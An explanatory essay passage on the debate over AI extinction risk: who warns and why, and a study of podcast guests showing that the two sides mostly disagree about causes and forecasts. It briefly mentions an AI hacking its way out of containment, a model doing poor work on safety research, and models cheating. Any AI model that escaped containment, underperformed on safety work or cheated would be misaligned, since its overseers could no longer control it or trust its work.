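People warned about the dangers of AI before there was an AI industry. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public, but he also mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the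 greatest threat to humanity's existence, a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Many of the people who warn of extinction also have little to gain from AI sales. Hinton left Google before speaking out, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that many experts who signed the 2023 statement were independent of the industry. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on the product AI companies are trying to build. The lawyer Matthew Butterick is suing AI companies and has reason to distrust their publicity. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) dismisses the idea of a rogue AI designing a supervirus as science fiction, but finds it plausible that AI could hack its way out of containment.

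People who are independent of the AI companies can still benefit from warning about extinction. Authors sell books, campaign groups raise donations, and Marcus estimates that those who warn of doom have attracted close to a billion dollars. Critics of the warnings can benefit too, since they also have readers and clients.

Companies can also have a commercial reason to play the danger down, since frightened voters may demand regulation. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers use milder words in public than in private. Ball and Marcus accept that at least some of the people issuing warnings believe them. The Argument's reviewer thinks the companies are "not bluffing" about their plans to build superintelligence.

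AI engineers' estimates of extinction risk may be sincere but mistaken, and the limits of their expertise are a better reason for caution than any financial motive. Marcus doubts that they know much about how the world works outside their own field, and Ball wonders where Hubinger got his figure of more than 10%. Engineers are well placed to judge how capable AI will become and whether they can control its goals, but the last step to extinction depends on epidemics, wars and how societies recover, and they have no special knowledge of these.

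### What the two sides actually disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the dispute in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a popular show about science and technology. They used three language models to summarise what guests said about AI in 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, and to break each guest's reasoning into premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairings, and in 82% of these the two directly contradicted each other.

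The table shows what the contradictions were about. It counts only root disagreements, those that would remain if the two people settled everything else. It leaves out the few per cent that were about definitions.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 26% | 11% |
| Facts: what is true now | 19% | 39% |
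| Values: what is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

Facts made up the largest share of what the guests said but a much smaller share of what they disagreed about. Two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and have similar views of current AI. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, much as a filter stops spam. Yampolskiy believes that no one can keep a self-modifying system safe forever, and that a fatal mistake allows no second attempt.

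The guests on one podcast do not represent everyone in the debate, and the reasons they gave in an interview may not be what convinced them. Language models also did most of the sorting, although two people checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. The main finding is more credible because months-long discussions between sceptics and worried forecasters supported the same conclusion. This finding also counts against the idea that one side simply cares more about humanity's future.

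Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose behavior its makers can anticipate, while pessimists see it as the result of a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. OpenAI's difficulty in explaining why its model did poor work on safety research fits the pessimists' description, but the low cheating rates of some models show that developers have at least some influence over how their models behave.

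New evidence can narrow that disagreement, but whether people would get a second chance is harder to settle. People recovered from every incident in 2026, which LeCun can cite as support for his view. Yampolskiy can reply that none of the systems was capable enough to prevent recovery.
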